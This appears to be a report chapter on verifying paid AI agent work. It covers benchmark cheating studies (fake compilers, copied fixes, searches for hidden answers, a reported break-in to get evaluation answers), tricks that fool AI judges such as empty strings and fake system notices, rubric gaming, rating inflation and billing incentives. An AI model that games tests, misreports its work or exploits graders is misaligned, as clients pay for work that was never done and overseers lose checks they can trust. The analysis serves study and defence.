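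One likely reason is that the number of visible tests did not grow with the programs. The short programs averaged 5,100 lines and had 53 visible tests, or one for every 96 lines. The long ones averaged 45,600 lines and had 54 visible tests, or one for every 844 lines.

The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent used an existing compiler to work out the correct output for every visible test, stored the results in a table and wrote a "compiler" that looked them up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so it kept the fake. An escrow contract that released payment at, say,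 90% of the visible tests would have paid for the fake but not for the real compiler.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare by their own classification. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The client loses money in either case, and would miss most of these failures by looking only for cheating.

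Hidden tests may help less than one would expect in catching deliberate cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which agents could easily hard-code the tested cases or edit the test files. An AI judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Showing the agents more tests had mixed results in SpecBench. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database job fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler rose by 25 points. The agents used models that are now old, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so current models may well do better.

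### Copied answers on SWE-Bench Pro

An agent that searches for an answer leaves a record of its search. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, reviewed 3,810 runs that had passed their checks on five benchmarks. They call a pass "unearned" if the work did not reflect a real solution to the task. They call an unearned pass a "violation" only if the record also shows a specific way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the score.

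A simple program first flagged suspicious steps, such as reading later versions of the code or contacting outside websites. An AI judge then read the whole run, using the flags as a guide, and treated the pass as legitimate unless it found evidence of a violation. If it called the pass legitimate, a second AI judge tried to establish a violation without seeing that verdict. If it called the pass unearned, the second judge checked whether the cited evidence supported that verdict. When the two disagreed, another model decided. Disagreements changed the outcome in 7.9% of cases.

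This method can separate sloppy work from cheating. One agent wrote all seven tests its task requested but put them in the wrong file, and the benchmark passed it anyway. Luo and colleagues count that pass as unearned and blame the check.

Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 34 when deciding only whether a pass was earned, and on 31 when they also had to identify the violations. The same person was stricter in every disagreement. The AI judges matched all 31 labels that the two agreed on. This is weak evidence of the judges' accuracy, because a perfect score on 31 cases is still compatible with an error rate of about one in ten, and the cases that two people agree on are probably the easier ones. The researchers' agreement on 34 runs (87%) is also only slightly higher than the roughly 83% that their statistics show would be expected by chance.

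Luo and colleagues compared each company's models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks from public projects. They looked at the tasks that those models had passed, and counted a task as a violation if any passing attempt on it was a violation.

| Model | Tasks compared | Violations | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15% to 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60% to 84% |
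| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4% to 25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59% to 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 4% |

In most of the violations, the agent found the project's fix in the code's version history. Across all five benchmarks, violations of this type fell from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra, and from 33 for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1. On the other four benchmarks, no model's violation rate was above 13%. The rate seems to depend heavily on whether the agent can find an existing answer.

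Luo and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, meaning that it reports what happened in these runs without establishing why. They used stored runs from past evaluations, and the setups differed in whether an agent could reach the code's history or the internet. If the newest models had less access, that alone could have lowered their rates. The researchers therefore don't attribute the drop to better alignment, meaning a stronger inclination to do what people intend.

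The rates also cover only the tasks that a model passed. A model that stops copying may fail a task, which removes that task from the comparison. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of its 70 tasks, while Fable 5 passed 52. On the 36 that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67%, so this effect accounts for only about 7 points of the 62-point fall. Opus 4.7 had more chances to be caught because it had three attempts at each task, while the others had one.

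The newer models legitimately solved some of the tasks on which the older ones had copied. On the 70 Fable tasks, legitimate passes rose from 13 with Fable 5 to 32 with Fable 5.1. On the 104 GPT tasks, they rose from 31 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 92 with GPT-6 Astra. Astra therefore legitimately solved most of the 71 tasks on which Sol had cheated. Sol might also have solved some of them legitimately if it had tried.

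An official repair normally works even when an agent has copied it, so a 73% violation rate does not mean that 73% of clients would have received bad software. But these benchmark tasks are old bugs that somebody has already fixed, while a client usually posts a bug on a marketplace because nobody has fixed it. The client therefore needs to know how an agent behaves when there is no repair to copy.

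### Looking for answers that do not exist

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, set up that situation with 20 tasks from three large open-source projects: Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler toolkit LLVM. Gui cut the agents off from the internet and removed all later versions of the code, so they could not find an existing repair. The agents could read the code but not change it, and had to propose a solution. Nine models each tried every task three times.

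Gui then looked for attempts to find the answer and ranked them by how far they went beyond what an engineer would normally do. Looking for later versions of the code was the mildest. Digging through the normally hidden storage behind the code's history was more serious, and searching the rest of the machine or probing the limits of the test environment was the most serious. Gui did not count browsing the history in the usual way or remembering a repair from training.

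Nearly every model searched. The agents typically began with honest work and started searching when they got stuck, so the attempts clustered on the harder tasks. Only two tasks had no attempts, and both were easy: correcting an email address in a file and adding a label for an image format. On a harder task, a DeepSeek model guessed that it was in a benchmark and that the repair might still be somewhere on the machine. It looked in several places, found nothing and went back to its own plan.

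Pay per task rewards this fallback. Suppose an operator's agent has spent $8 on honest work and can see that the tests still fail. The operator cannot recover the $8, but a 50-cent shortcut with a 60% chance of passing is worth $11.50 on average. Even an operator whose agent nearly always works honestly would earn more by letting it cheat on the jobs it cannot do.

Across the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched in nine and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in six. Kimi K2.7 searched in one, where it checked the installed software packages, which Gui considers a reasonable step for that task. Claude Opus 4.8 made the same check on the same task and did no other searching in any of the 20 tasks.

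Gui's counts probably include some innocent behaviour. For instance, the most serious group includes listing the libraries on a machine, which an honest engineer might also do. Gui also chose tasks hard enough to provoke searching, so the results do not show how often it happens in ordinary work. Gui argues that the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. This fits what is known about training on flawed checks, but Gui did not train any models to test it.

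The study cannot confirm or contradict the declines on SWE-Bench Pro, because Gui tested no GPT, Gemini, Grok or Qwen model and no Claude model newer than Opus 4.8. Most of the nine models Gui tested came from Chinese developers, whereas Luo and colleagues reported only on Anthropic and OpenAI models. Gui concludes from the Opus 4.8 results that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but one model is too little evidence for that, given that Fable 5 had the highest violation rate in the Scale AI study.

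In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to an evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

### A solved problem or fewer open loopholes

CheatBench helps to interpret the falls because Phan and colleagues deliberately planted an opportunity to cheat in every task. They tested nine agents on ten kinds of task. In the software tasks, the fix was in the code's history, as it often was on SWE-Bench Pro. In the "knowledge work" tasks, the agent had to prepare documents for a client and pass a quality review, and could find a competitor's finished version. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each agent tried to cheat. The overall figure averages all ten kinds of task, including one that measures how far the agent shifts its estimates to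 please the user.

| Agent's model | Software | Knowledge work | All ten kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50 | 45 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 100 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 55 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 53 | 94 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 100 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68 | 100 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 40 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15 | 55 | 78 |

GPT-6 Astra could have copied the repairs in the software tasks but never tried to, so at least part of the fall on SWE-Bench Pro probably reflects a real change in the model rather than a closed loophole. But the change is narrow, since Astra tried to get at the competitor's work in more than half of the knowledge-work runs, and Fable 5.1 did so in all of them. The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have mostly stopped using one well-known loophole. Their developers may have trained them specifically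 to avoid it, though none of these studies tests that.

Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than the rest but opened planted proofs in 62% of the mathematics runs. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the planted opportunities.

The high scores should also be read with some caution, because honest work could not pass several of these checks. In one task, the agent had to count the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, and the checker falsely rejected the true count and accepted only a planted number. Agents seem to cheat more when honest work looks hopeless. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task so that the agent only had to show its ability against "other players" instead of beating the best chess programs, and Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%. Cheating rates on jobs an agent can do honestly are probably lower than the table suggests,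 but a marketplace will also contain jobs too hard for the agents that take them.

A client can ask for honest work, but the results are uneven. When Phan and colleagues added the instruction "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work", the overall rate fell from 47% to 4% for Astra and from 46% to 16% for Fable 5.1, but rose from 75% to 80% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) reports that a similar instruction sharply reduced copying by three open-weight models on software tasks and barely affected their ability to solve them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6. There, an instruction that stressed valid results lowered the cheating rate by only six percentage points, from more than half.

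On a marketplace, though, the operator makes the final decision about what the agent is told, and also chooses the software that connects the model to its tools. That software can affect cheating as much as the model does. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's software to a general-purpose alternative, its average cheating rate rose from 42% to 97%. The rate changed little for other models, and for Astra it fell slightly. Unlike an operator, nobody in these experiments stood to profit from the cheating.

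## AI judges

Markets use AI judges for work that no program can assess, such as the research in the blog post about agent marketplaces. AI judges can also help when a task has a right answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three programs that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer. The programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on average they rejected 14% of the right ones, because fixed rules fail to match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". On general science questions, one program rejected more than half of the right answers. Huang and colleagues then had a small language model recheck every rejected answer. A model trained with this combined check averaged 57.3 on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 for one trained with the program alone.

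### What the judge reads

The judge receives the client's brief and the submission, and sometimes a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points). A rubric for the blog post might give three points for explaining how agents get paid, two for comparing the fees of three marketplaces, and one for listing sources. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, so a post that meets only the first and last earns four points out of six.

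Chainlink's *Agent Labor* describes a hackathon prototype of a job market that works roughly this way, but without a rubric. The judge gets the job description, the submission and any attached files, and answers "approved", "not approved" or "cheated". Cheating, which includes trying to manipulate the judge, lowers the worker's trust score by ten points. Poor work carries no penalty, so an agent may as well submit whatever it has.

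A judge that gets only these documents cannot check what happened outside them. If an agent reports that it phoned twelve suppliers for quotes, the judge can assess whether the quotes look plausible, but it cannot tell whether the agent made the calls.

### Rewarding the look of good work

Earlier research found that AI judges tend to favour long answers, flattery and answers that vouch for themselves. Studying how a model learns to exploit such preferences is hard because nobody knows the true quality of each answer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding preferences they had chosen. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, good wishes, self-praise or a particular layout. The researchers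 trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the combined score and tracked the normal score and the bonus separately.

They tried each of the four features on two kinds of task, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting between steps 68 and 478. The total kept rising while the normal score stalled or fell. On a separate instruction-following test, the model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus and 31.7 before any training.

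The model tended to find a feature sooner if its better answers already contained that feature. There were only six cases, and the planted bonus may well be larger than a real judge's bias, but the pattern makes sense. Training on good answers also makes the features that usually accompany them more common, and the model can later produce those features without the rest of a good answer.

### Answers with nothing in them

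Some judges accept submissions that contain no work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge kept marking as correct. They then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions by submitting ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, as answers. Every judge had the correct answer for comparison.

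| AI judge | Empty answers accepted, on average | Highest rate for one string on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12% | 58% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained | 0.1% | 3% |

The judge also sees the question, which seems to be part of the problem. When the researchers removed the question and left only the reference and the submission, Qwen2.5 72B's rate on school arithmetic fell from 88% to zero. Perhaps a strong model solves the problem itself and then grades its own solution. The retrained judge in the last row was trained on 180,000 examples, including 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong.

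Newer judges do better than these old ones, though not consistently. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a list of 14 tricks and found that Qwen3.8 27B accepted "Thought process:" on only 1.5% of mathematics problems and almost never accepted the others. Qwen3.6 35B also rejected nearly all the tricks, but accepted a lone "{" 85% of the time.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a more elaborate trick that an agent at Meta found. The benchmark gives agents errands on a simulated smartphone, such as finding the contact the user has the most appointments with. Its verifier compares every action that changes something with a solution a person prepared. Identifiers must match exactly, while an AI judge decides whether free text, such as a message to the user, means the same as the text in that solution.

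When the researchers used this verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code. One message began to state the user's most common contact but had a long piece of template code where the name belonged. The code caused the judge to accept wrong answers. This happened on search tasks, where the judge matters a great deal because the final message is the only action to check. Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit with a simple check on message style, the same for every task, but they could add it only after noticing the code.

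In a test of how much the prepared solutions help, using 450 runs that people had labelled, 47% of the runs accepted by an AI judge on its own were failures, compared with 1% for the full verifier. A client with a one-off job rarely has a solution to compare the agent's work with, and a client that had one would have little need for the agent.

### Which flaw a model finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin proposed a simple way to predict which of a judge's flaws an agent will exploit. A model can learn a trick only if it sometimes tries the trick and the judge sometimes accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates. In their set-up, the model wrote 256 answers per training step. A trick that makes up 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that makes up only 0.3% of answers and passes 90% of the time earns about 0.7, so the model should learn the first trick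 sooner, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

Their 14 tricks included a fake system notice ordering the judge to say yes and an unsupported claim that certain theorems prove the answer correct. The 1.5-billion-parameter model used these tricks unprompted only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers first trained it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by tricks. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the model. The researchers recorded their predictions before running the main training 36 times, using seven judges with between 0.5 billion and 35 billion parameters.

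The model learned to exploit a trick in 12 runs. In all 12, the product of the judge's acceptance rate for each trick and the model's own rate of using it had correctly predicted which trick the model would exploit first. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first trick in six runs, and the model's rate of use alone in two.

The researchers tested the method harder in ten more runs. In four, they blocked one trick with a fixed rule, and in three of those the product correctly predicted which trick the model would exploit first. In the other six, they had taught the model just two tricks, chosen so that the simpler predictions would sometimes fail, and the product was right every time. Blocking a trick gave little protection. In the two runs where they blocked the trick the model had previously exploited first, another appeared only 10 and 20 steps later than the original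 had.

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the untrained model solved about one time in six. When few answers in a group pass, each pass influences the model more, and an accepted trick on a hard problem had about 2.6 times as much influence as one on an easy problem. Agents also seem to cheat more on tasks they cannot do honestly, so a marketplace should probably expect the most gaming on its hardest jobs.

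The results also count against choosing a judge by its accuracy alone. One judge told right answers from wrong ones better than the model it was built from (98% against 93%). But on hard problems, the model being trained learned to fool the more accurate judge in all three attempts and the less accurate one in only one. Huang and colleagues had seen the same reversal with this pair. The safest judge in both studies was xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. No trick fooled it on more than 0.4% of problems.

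The method predicts only the first trick. In several runs, the model later switched to a trick that the judge accepted more often. The evidence also comes from one small model on mathematics problems, and without the planted examples the model learned no tricks within 300 steps. More importantly, the method is about agents that find a flaw by chance. An operator who already knows the flaw can tell the agent to use it, and then the risk depends on how often the judge accepts the trick.

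### Gaming the rubric

A detailed rubric relies less on the judge's general impression, but an agent can aim at each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to earn rubric points on medical and science questions. The points were awarded by either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive one. At regular intervals, three leading models from different companies marked the same answers. The researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited but all three other models rejected.

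| | GPT-4o-mini, start of training | GPT-4o-mini, end of training | GPT-OSS-120B, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% | 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19% to 28% |

By the end of training, the model graded by GPT-4o-mini, the cheap judge, was mostly learning to earn points it did not deserve. An ordinary accuracy test beforehand would have given little warning of this. On medical answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the stronger judges on 17% of criteria and wrongly credited 10%.

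The most common mistake, a third of more than 53,000 cases, was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. For example, if the blog post's rubric asked for a comparison of fees *and* an explanation of the differences, a paragraph that only listed the fees could get full credit. In about a fifth of the cases, the judge credited an answer that was merely on the right topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in about the same proportions, but only a seventh as many.

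A stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubric. The three leading models compared answers from the medical model trained with that judge to the original model's answers. They chose the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they had the rubric, but the original model's on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

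Mahmoud and colleagues think the reason is that rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it includes. About 90% of the points in their rubrics were for something the answer should contain, and only 9% were for avoiding faults or for claims whose truth the judge had to check. Listing what a good post should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong. An agent can therefore raise its score by adding another section, whether or not it is true.

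The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the rubrics, and every judge in the comparison was an AI. But AI judges usually favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here is fairly persuasive. One result points the other way, because the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Those rubrics also mostly reward answers for including things, though less heavily.

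Developers have begun working to prevent agents from gaming AI judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the judge's rubric at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric's defects before training starts.

### Asking several judges

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same work, because language models generate text partly at random. According to GenLayer, a blockchain network on which AI models settle contracts, models answer the same question differently, sometimes accurately and sometimes not. An agent may therefore get a weak post accepted by resubmitting it, whereas a patch that fails a test will fail it again.

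The usual remedy is to have several judges vote. Suppose that three judges each accept bad work 10% of the time and that their errors are independent. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.1%, so a majority accepts bad work 2.8% of the time. But if the judges are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, the majority still accepts bad work 10% of the time.

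Judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each judge was wrong about 8% of the time. The majority vote was wrong 6.7% of the time, compared with about 1.8% if the judges' errors had been independent. On 300 pairs about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, below their average accuracy of 71%.

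Statisticians express this as an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With r = 0.56, the three judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the effective number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

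All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time. The vote was no better than the best single judge on that set of questions and worse on two other sets, though a client would not know in advance which judge was best. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

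In Hossain and colleagues' tests, mixing strong and weak models made the judges' errors more independent. The mixed panel's vote was the most accurate on the safety pairs, but on the other 400 pairs the three strong judges did better without the weak ones. Nobody in either study was trying to fool the judges, whereas an agent trying to do so would look for a flaw they share.

Voting has another weakness, even when judges' errors are independent. A majority vote amplifies each judge's inclination, so work that a single judge would pass more than half the time passes even more often. Suppose AI judges replace the tests in the $20 bug-fix example, with the same chances of passing and no charge for the extra judges.

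| Rule | Honest work passes | Shortcut passes | Profit, honest | Profit, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 60% | $10.00 | $11.50 |
| Majority of three independent judges | 97.2% | 64.8% | $11.44 | $12.46 |
| All three independent judges must accept | 72.9% | 21.6% | $6.58 | $3.82 |
| Three identical judges, either rule | 90% | 60% | $10.00 | $11.50 |

Requiring all three to accept is the only rule here that makes honest work pay better, but it also rejects more than a quarter of the good fixes. Repeated votes by one model can also do harm in practice. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B reason before each verdict and took the majority of five runs, its acceptance rate for empty answers rose from 13% to 40%. The same change lowered the larger Qwen model's rate from 67% to 51%. They changed the reasoning and the voting together, so the effect of each is unclear.

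Some payment systems rely heavily on votes. In the Agent Labor design, several computers each ask a language model for a verdict, and more than two-thirds must return the same one. This guards against a computer misreporting its verdict, perhaps because its operator was bribed, but not against the model's mistakes if every computer asks the same model. The demonstration ran on a single computer, and the project lists using several models as a future plan.

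GenLayer's validators, the computers that vote, can each use a different model. One validator proposes a result, the others check it, and anyone can appeal the decision to a larger group. In DefiLlama's *A conversation with David Riudor, founding member of GenLayer*, Riudor argues that the majority decision stays reliable even if some models fail. That is true if the failures are unrelated, but if they are as closely related as Kohli found, an appeal to more models will often repeat the original mistake.

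HackQuest's *Docket Arbiter* describes a prototype in which one AI evaluator reviews the work in good faith and another looks for missing requirements and weaknesses. A further AI step can arbitrate. This may catch errors that a second ordinary review would miss, though Hossain and colleagues found that judges given the same style of prompt shared no more errors than judges given different styles. Their study compared two ways of asking for a rating and did not test telling a judge to find fault.

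## Customer ratings, closed tickets and other signals of satisfaction

Customer ratings, closed support tickets and the absence of complaints cost almost nothing to collect. Customers also often know things that no outside judge could find out, such as whether shoppers can now use their discount codes.

Customer ratings are reliable only if customers notice whether the work was good, respond, and answer frankly. If a support agent tells a customer that a refund will arrive in five days, the customer may well give five stars on the spot, and that rating stays even if the refund never comes.

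### Why ratings drift upwards

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online market where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. At the end of a contract, the employer rated the freelancer from one to five stars on six aspects of the job. Neither side saw the other's rating before giving its own, so a freelancer could not retaliate for a bad score by giving one.

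The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts with a perfect score went from 33% to 85% in six years. Better work would also raise scores, so the researchers looked for other signs of how satisfied employers were.

For ten months, the platform had also asked employers for a private rating, which neither the freelancer nor future employers could see. Private ratings fell over that time while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. Employers almost never rated a freelancer well in private and badly in public.

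As a second measure, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early written comments to predict the number of stars, then applied it to later ones. The comments had become warmer, but not by nearly enough to explain the rise in stars, and the researchers attribute more than half of the rise over six years to rating inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

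The platform then began to show future employers each freelancer's average private rating. Private ratings started rising immediately, while the tone of the comments changed little. Fear of angry freelancers alone should not have caused this rise, because the platform released the ratings in batches and freelancers could rarely tell who had given which. Employers apparently did not want to damage a freelancer's prospects. That would also explain why the inflation continued, because once nearly everyone has five stars, a four-star rating hurts a freelancer's prospects about as much as a two-star rating once did.

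Filippas and colleagues see an inherent tension between giving ratings consequences and keeping them informative. Tying payment to a rating adds to its consequences. If an escrow contract had released the fee for ratings of four stars or more, over a quarter of the employers who never wanted to hire the freelancer again would have paid in full.

AI agents may benefit less from this kindness. In the researchers' model, rating inflation depends on how much the rater minds giving a bad score, and they suggest that this is why ratings of products on Amazon are more spread out. Few customers will worry about harming a chatbot with a bad score, though some may feel differently about a one-person operator who asks them nicely for five stars. Separately, operators can get ratings from false accounts.

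A scoring formula can also let workers manipulate their scores. This platform weighted each rating by the value of the contract, so a freelancer who also had large contracts could neglect small ones with almost no effect on their average. For example, five stars on a $5,000 job and one star on a $50 job would average 4.96.

### Drivers who switch off their apps

Ride-hailing drivers can influence their pay more directly. Uber adds a surge fee when there are too few drivers to meet demand. If all the drivers in an area switch off their apps, the software registers a shortage and raises the fare. The drivers can then switch their apps back on and collect the higher fare.

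*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with two drivers to work out when this pays. In an invented example, the normal fare is $10, the surge fee is at most $10, and there are 1.6 customers on average for the two drivers. The paper's formulas then give a driver the following average earnings.

| | Other driver stays on | Other driver switches off |
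|---|---|---|
| Stay on | $8.00 | $13.75 |
| Switch off | $8.25 | $16.00 |

Switching off pays better whatever the other driver does. But with only 1.2 customers, a driver who switches off alone earns $2.33 instead of $6.00, so switching off works only if the drivers trust each other. The model also assumes that drivers can switch back on and accept a customer before the price falls again.

The researchers then compared prices on 137 routes in 59 urban areas. At Reagan National Airport in Washington, where earlier reports had described drivers doing this together, the surge fee jumped repeatedly in the evenings. The jumps had no apparent relation to the passenger capacity of arriving planes. Prices followed a similar pattern in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai, but there the researchers only infer that drivers caused it. Uber responded to the reports from Washington by capping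 the surge fee. The cap may not help much, because in the version of the model where higher fares deter customers, a small surge fee gives drivers *more* reason to switch off.

If a marketplace raised its prices whenever few agents were available, an operator with a hundred AI agents could create a shortage alone by withholding them. Drivers trying to do the same would have to trust one another, and a hundred of them would need a good deal of organising.

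A bonus for each completed trip creates a cruder opportunity to cheat. Say a ride costs $10, the driver keeps $7.50, and the platform adds a $5 bonus to attract drivers to a new city. A driver who books the ride from a second phone pays $10 and receives $12.50. The platform records a paid trip and a satisfied passenger, even though nobody travelled. Bonuses for restaurant deliveries would be open to the same fraud, with an accomplice placing orders for which no food is delivered.

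### Cheating and self-defence

Drivers can try to beat the software without cheating. *Uber drivers are gaming the system and even going offline en masse* (University of Warwick, 2017) summarises research by Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson, who interviewed Uber drivers in New York and London and read 1,012 posts from a drivers' forum. One driver urged the others to "stay logged off until surge". Some accepted the first passenger on a shared ride and then logged off to avoid a detour for the next. Another had ignored requests for shared rides until the app stopped sending them.

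These drivers also had serious complaints. Commission rates and bonus targets differed from driver to driver, and Uber did not explain how it calculated them. The software could automatically ban drivers for low ratings or for not following its instructions, and they could object only by email. Drivers also believed that the app withheld rides when they were close to earning a bonus. The interviews can't show whether it did, and the drivers could not find out.

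A useful test is whether anyone paid for something that did not happen. A fake ride is fraud, even if the bonus scheme is unfair. A driver who turns down an unprofitable ride or works for several apps may be breaking the platform's rules, but no passenger has paid for a ride that never came. The mass log-offs are harder to judge because passengers get a real ride but pay extra due to a shortage the drivers created. This can look like a strike or like price-fixing, depending on the point of view.

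An operator will get paid more often if it tells its AI agent to write answers in the format a checking program requires, or if it avoids clients whose verifiers reject good work. Neither is gaming, because the client gets what it paid for. A marketplace that treated every attempt to score better as an offence would mostly catch honest operators whose clients have bad verifiers.

### Paying per resolved conversation

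Companies now buy AI customer service by the result. Intercom's agent, Fin, answers questions from a business's customers, and the business pays $0.99 for each "outcome". The most common outcome is probably a resolution, which is either confirmed, as when the customer writes "that helped", or assumed. Under Fin's published terms, a resolution is assumed when the customer stays silent for 24 hours after Fin's last answer. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* gives further cases for businesses that use Fin inside Intercom's own software.

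| What the customer does | Charge |
|---|---|
| Says that the answer helped | $0.99 |
| Gets an answer and never replies | $0.99 |
| Gets an answer, is frustrated by it and just leaves | $0.99 |
| Asks for a person and is passed to one | None |
| Asks for a person, is asked for more details first and goes quiet | $0.99 |
| Doesn't reply to a clarifying question from Fin | None |
| Comes back to the same conversation later for more help | Fin cancels the charge |

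The terms offer some protection, since Fin charges at most once per conversation and by default passes a customer to a person without charge if it detects frustration. But the refund covers only customers who return to the same conversation. The terms include no provision for those who give up on the chat and phone instead.

Zendesk, a competitor, has used a stricter count since 18 May 2026. After 72 hours of silence, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent solved the problem. If so, Zendesk records a "verified resolution", which counts against the client's allowance. Otherwise it records a "contained resolution", which doesn't. This is better for the client than charging whenever the conversation goes silent. But the model can't check from the text whether a promised refund arrived. Zendesk also sells the agent, runs the model that checks its work and earns more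 when that model approves, which is the conflict of interest that Stone warned about in marketplaces.

Fin's sales version has a stronger incentive. Inside Intercom, Fin asks potential buyers questions and decides whether they meet criteria the client wrote. Intercom charges $9.99 for a buyer who meets them and $0.99 for one who doesn't, so it earns about ten times as much when Fin reads the criteria leniently and qualifies a buyer who would otherwise fail.

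An agent tuned on the number of resolutions could learn to discourage follow-up questions without anyone intending it. For example, a customer might write only "my bill is wrong". The agent can ask which charge the customer means, or guess and answer straight away. Suppose 30% of customers never reply to the question and the rest get the right answer. Suppose also that a guess is right half the time, and that 60% of customers who get a wrong answer give up silently while the others ask to speak to a person.

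| | Problems solved | Conversations billed | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 70% | 70% | $0.69 |
| Guess | 50% | 80% | $0.79 |

The numbers are invented, but Fin's terms do charge for a conversation when the customer goes silent after an answer, and not when the customer goes silent after a question. A vendor that tested versions of its agent and kept those with the most resolutions would keep the one that guesses. It would probably also keep a version that ended every answer with "This should fully resolve your issue", or one that demanded an account number before handing the customer to a person.

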